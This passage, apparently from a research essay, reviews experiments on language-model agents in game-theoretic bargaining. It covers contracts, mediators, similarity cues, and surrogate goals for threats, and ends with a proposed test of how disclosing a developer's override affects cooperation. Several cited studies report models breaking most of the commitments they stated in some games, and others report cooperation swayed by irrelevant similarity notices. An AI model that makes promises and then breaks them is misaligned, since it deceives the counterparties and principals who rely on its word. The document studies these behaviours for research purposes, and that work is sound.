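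Contracts and mediators did best, and both bind the players who accept them. This supports Christiano's reply to Dai, since models that defect when left alone will cooperate if someone enforces the deal. The results for reputation are less encouraging for a developer who hopes to rely on its own, although players saw only three past rounds. Nobody in the experiment could revoke a contract or withdraw a mediator, so the results don't show how much of the benefit would survive an override.

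Promises without enforcement are much less dependable. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke their stated commitments over ten rounds of several games, with copies of one model in every role. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the GPT model broke 97% of its commitments on average and the Claude model 27%. Llama broke nearly all of its commitments in that game but 10% in a game about sharing a common resource, where GPT broke 74%.

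These rates can also change quickly. In a game about paying into a common pot, GPT broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. GPT may not have become more generous, since a player also keeps its commitment if it announces that it will pay nothing and then pays nothing.

A counterparty should therefore give little weight to an unsupported statement that nobody will use an override, especially if a model decides when to use it. The study is weaker evidence about companies, which must also consider how customers and courts would respond.

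### When the announcement itself changes behaviour

Models may react to the mere mention of an override, whatever the override means for their payoffs. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with a different announcement in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They told nine models how similar their opponent was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who expects a similar opponent to make the same choice has some reason to cooperate, although philosophers disagree about whether it is a good reason.

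When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. Each rate comes from only ten samples, so the percentages are rough.

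Some of this cooperation depended little on evidence of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models sometimes cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still treated it as a reason to cooperate. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

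Models also overestimated how similar they were. When the researchers computed similarity scores from how often two models gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, the scores were low and the models achieved under 2% of the possible gain from cooperation. When the models instead rated their similarity after reading the answers and explanations, they achieved 62%.

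The words "limited override" might therefore reassure a model even if the limit is ineffective, or "override" might alarm it even if the developer could never profit from using one. Similarity is also weak evidence where overrides exist, because two copies of the same model can have developers with different plans. The study didn't test how models would respond to an override, since no player in it had a developer who could step in.

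### Threats and go-betweens

The experiments so far concern promises, and there is less evidence about refusals. The most relevant work on language models is the test of surrogate goals by Oesterheld and colleagues. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. An agent with a working surrogate goal should give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one.

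They tried four methods on older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, sampling 20 responses to each threat:

- A prompt explained the surrogate goal and asked the model to adopt it.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
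- A variant of that procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the target behaviour best. The three-step procedure came close, and the simple prompt did far worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. On a separate set of 1,216 scenarios without threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. However, the three-step procedure was not reliable on every model. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable responses.

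The three-step procedure works partly because the model receives only the translated threat when it responds, so it can't refuse to give in on the grounds that the real threat is harmless. A developer with an override does know that the real threat is harmless, so Bob would still be tempted to intervene. The experiment shows that developers can quite precisely change how an agent responds to threats, which means they could also change it back. No opponent in the experiment had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, so the problem of credibility remains open.

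Evidence from people is older and just as indirect. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) ask why face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory but often breaks down in the real world. Their explanation is that real negotiations are usually conducted by agents of the people with something at stake. If they are right, an override could rescue some deals by letting the principals settle them directly. But the other side can't read a human agent's instructions as it can read code, so a human agent has less credibility to lose.

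The 2024 bargaining experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to comparing revocable and binding commitments. It supports the worry that an override that is easy to use invites high demands. However, its responders chose their own commitments and the price of breaking them, whereas someone else can decide to break an AI agent's commitment.

### A direct test

A direct test would be cheap, since Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than $50 on all their experiments. The following design is an unpublished proposal.

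One language model plays the developer and another plays the counterparty, each told to maximise its own payoff. The developer's agent is a short program that the counterparty can read. It cooperates conditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma and refuses to accept less than 5 of the 10 units in the demand game. The counterparty submits its own program in the Prisoner's Dilemma and locks in a demand for 5 or 8 units in the demand game. A developer with an override may then use it.

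The game software, which neither side controls, tells the counterparty what kind of override the agent has, if any, and enforces any limits on it. When the override is hidden, the counterparty learns only what share of all agents have one. That share is 30% in some games and 80% in others. The thresholds calculated earlier for both games lie between these values, so comparing them tests whether staying silent protects a developer.

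| The agent's override | Predicted result in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Predicted result in the demand game |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the counterparty knows it | Both cooperate and get 3 | Counterparty locks 5, and each gets 5 |
| Hidden, when 30% of agents have one | Counterparty cooperates and gets 0, developer gets 5 | Counterparty locks 5, and each gets 5 |
| Hidden, when 80% of agents have one | Both defect and get 1 | Counterparty locks 8, developer gets 2 |
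| Disclosed and discretionary | Both defect and get 1 | Counterparty locks 8, developer gets 2 |
| Disclosed, with a flag that shows in time when it is in use | Both cooperate and get 3 | Counterparty locks 8, developer gets 2 |
| Disclosed and halt-only, cancelling the deal for both sides | Both cooperate and get 3 | Counterparty locks 5, and each gets 5 |

If an agent's code is only as trustworthy as the developer who can override it, cooperation should collapse once the counterparty learns that the developer can override the agent at will. Evidence that the developer has held back from using this power should restore some cooperation, but making the agent's code clearer should not. Announcing a limit on overrides without enforcing it would have no effect. To test this, some experimental games should include a limit that is announced but not enforced.

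The view that disclosure invites exploitation mainly predicts that, in the demand game, counterparties will demand 8 more often against a disclosed discretionary override than against no override or a hidden one they think unlikely. They should also demand 8 often against the override with a flag, since they want the developer to override the agent. If counterparties lock 5 in all these cases, the worry is exaggerated, at least for the models tested.

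People who think disclosure can support conditional cooperation should expect the flag to restore cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the developer can still take control at any time before the deal is final. They also expect counterparties to value an agent that somebody can correct. The experimenters could test this by adding the 10% fault from the earlier example and letting the counterparty refuse the deal and receive 1. Disclosing an override that works only on faults should then make the counterparty more willing to deal.

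The similarity study suggests a control in which some counterparties receive an equally official notice about something irrelevant, such as the developer's power to rename the agent. If that also changes their choices, they are reacting partly to the notice itself. The test also needs more than ten samples per condition. About 80 independent games in each would normally be enough to tell a cooperation rate of 60% from one of 80%. Several models should play, since behavior varied so much between models in the other experiments.

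People should also play the counterparty in some games, since most responders in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment demanded much less than a selfish player would. If people lock in a demand of 5 when an override is disclosed and AI agents lock in 8, a developer would need to know whether it faces a person or an AI agent before deciding what to reveal.
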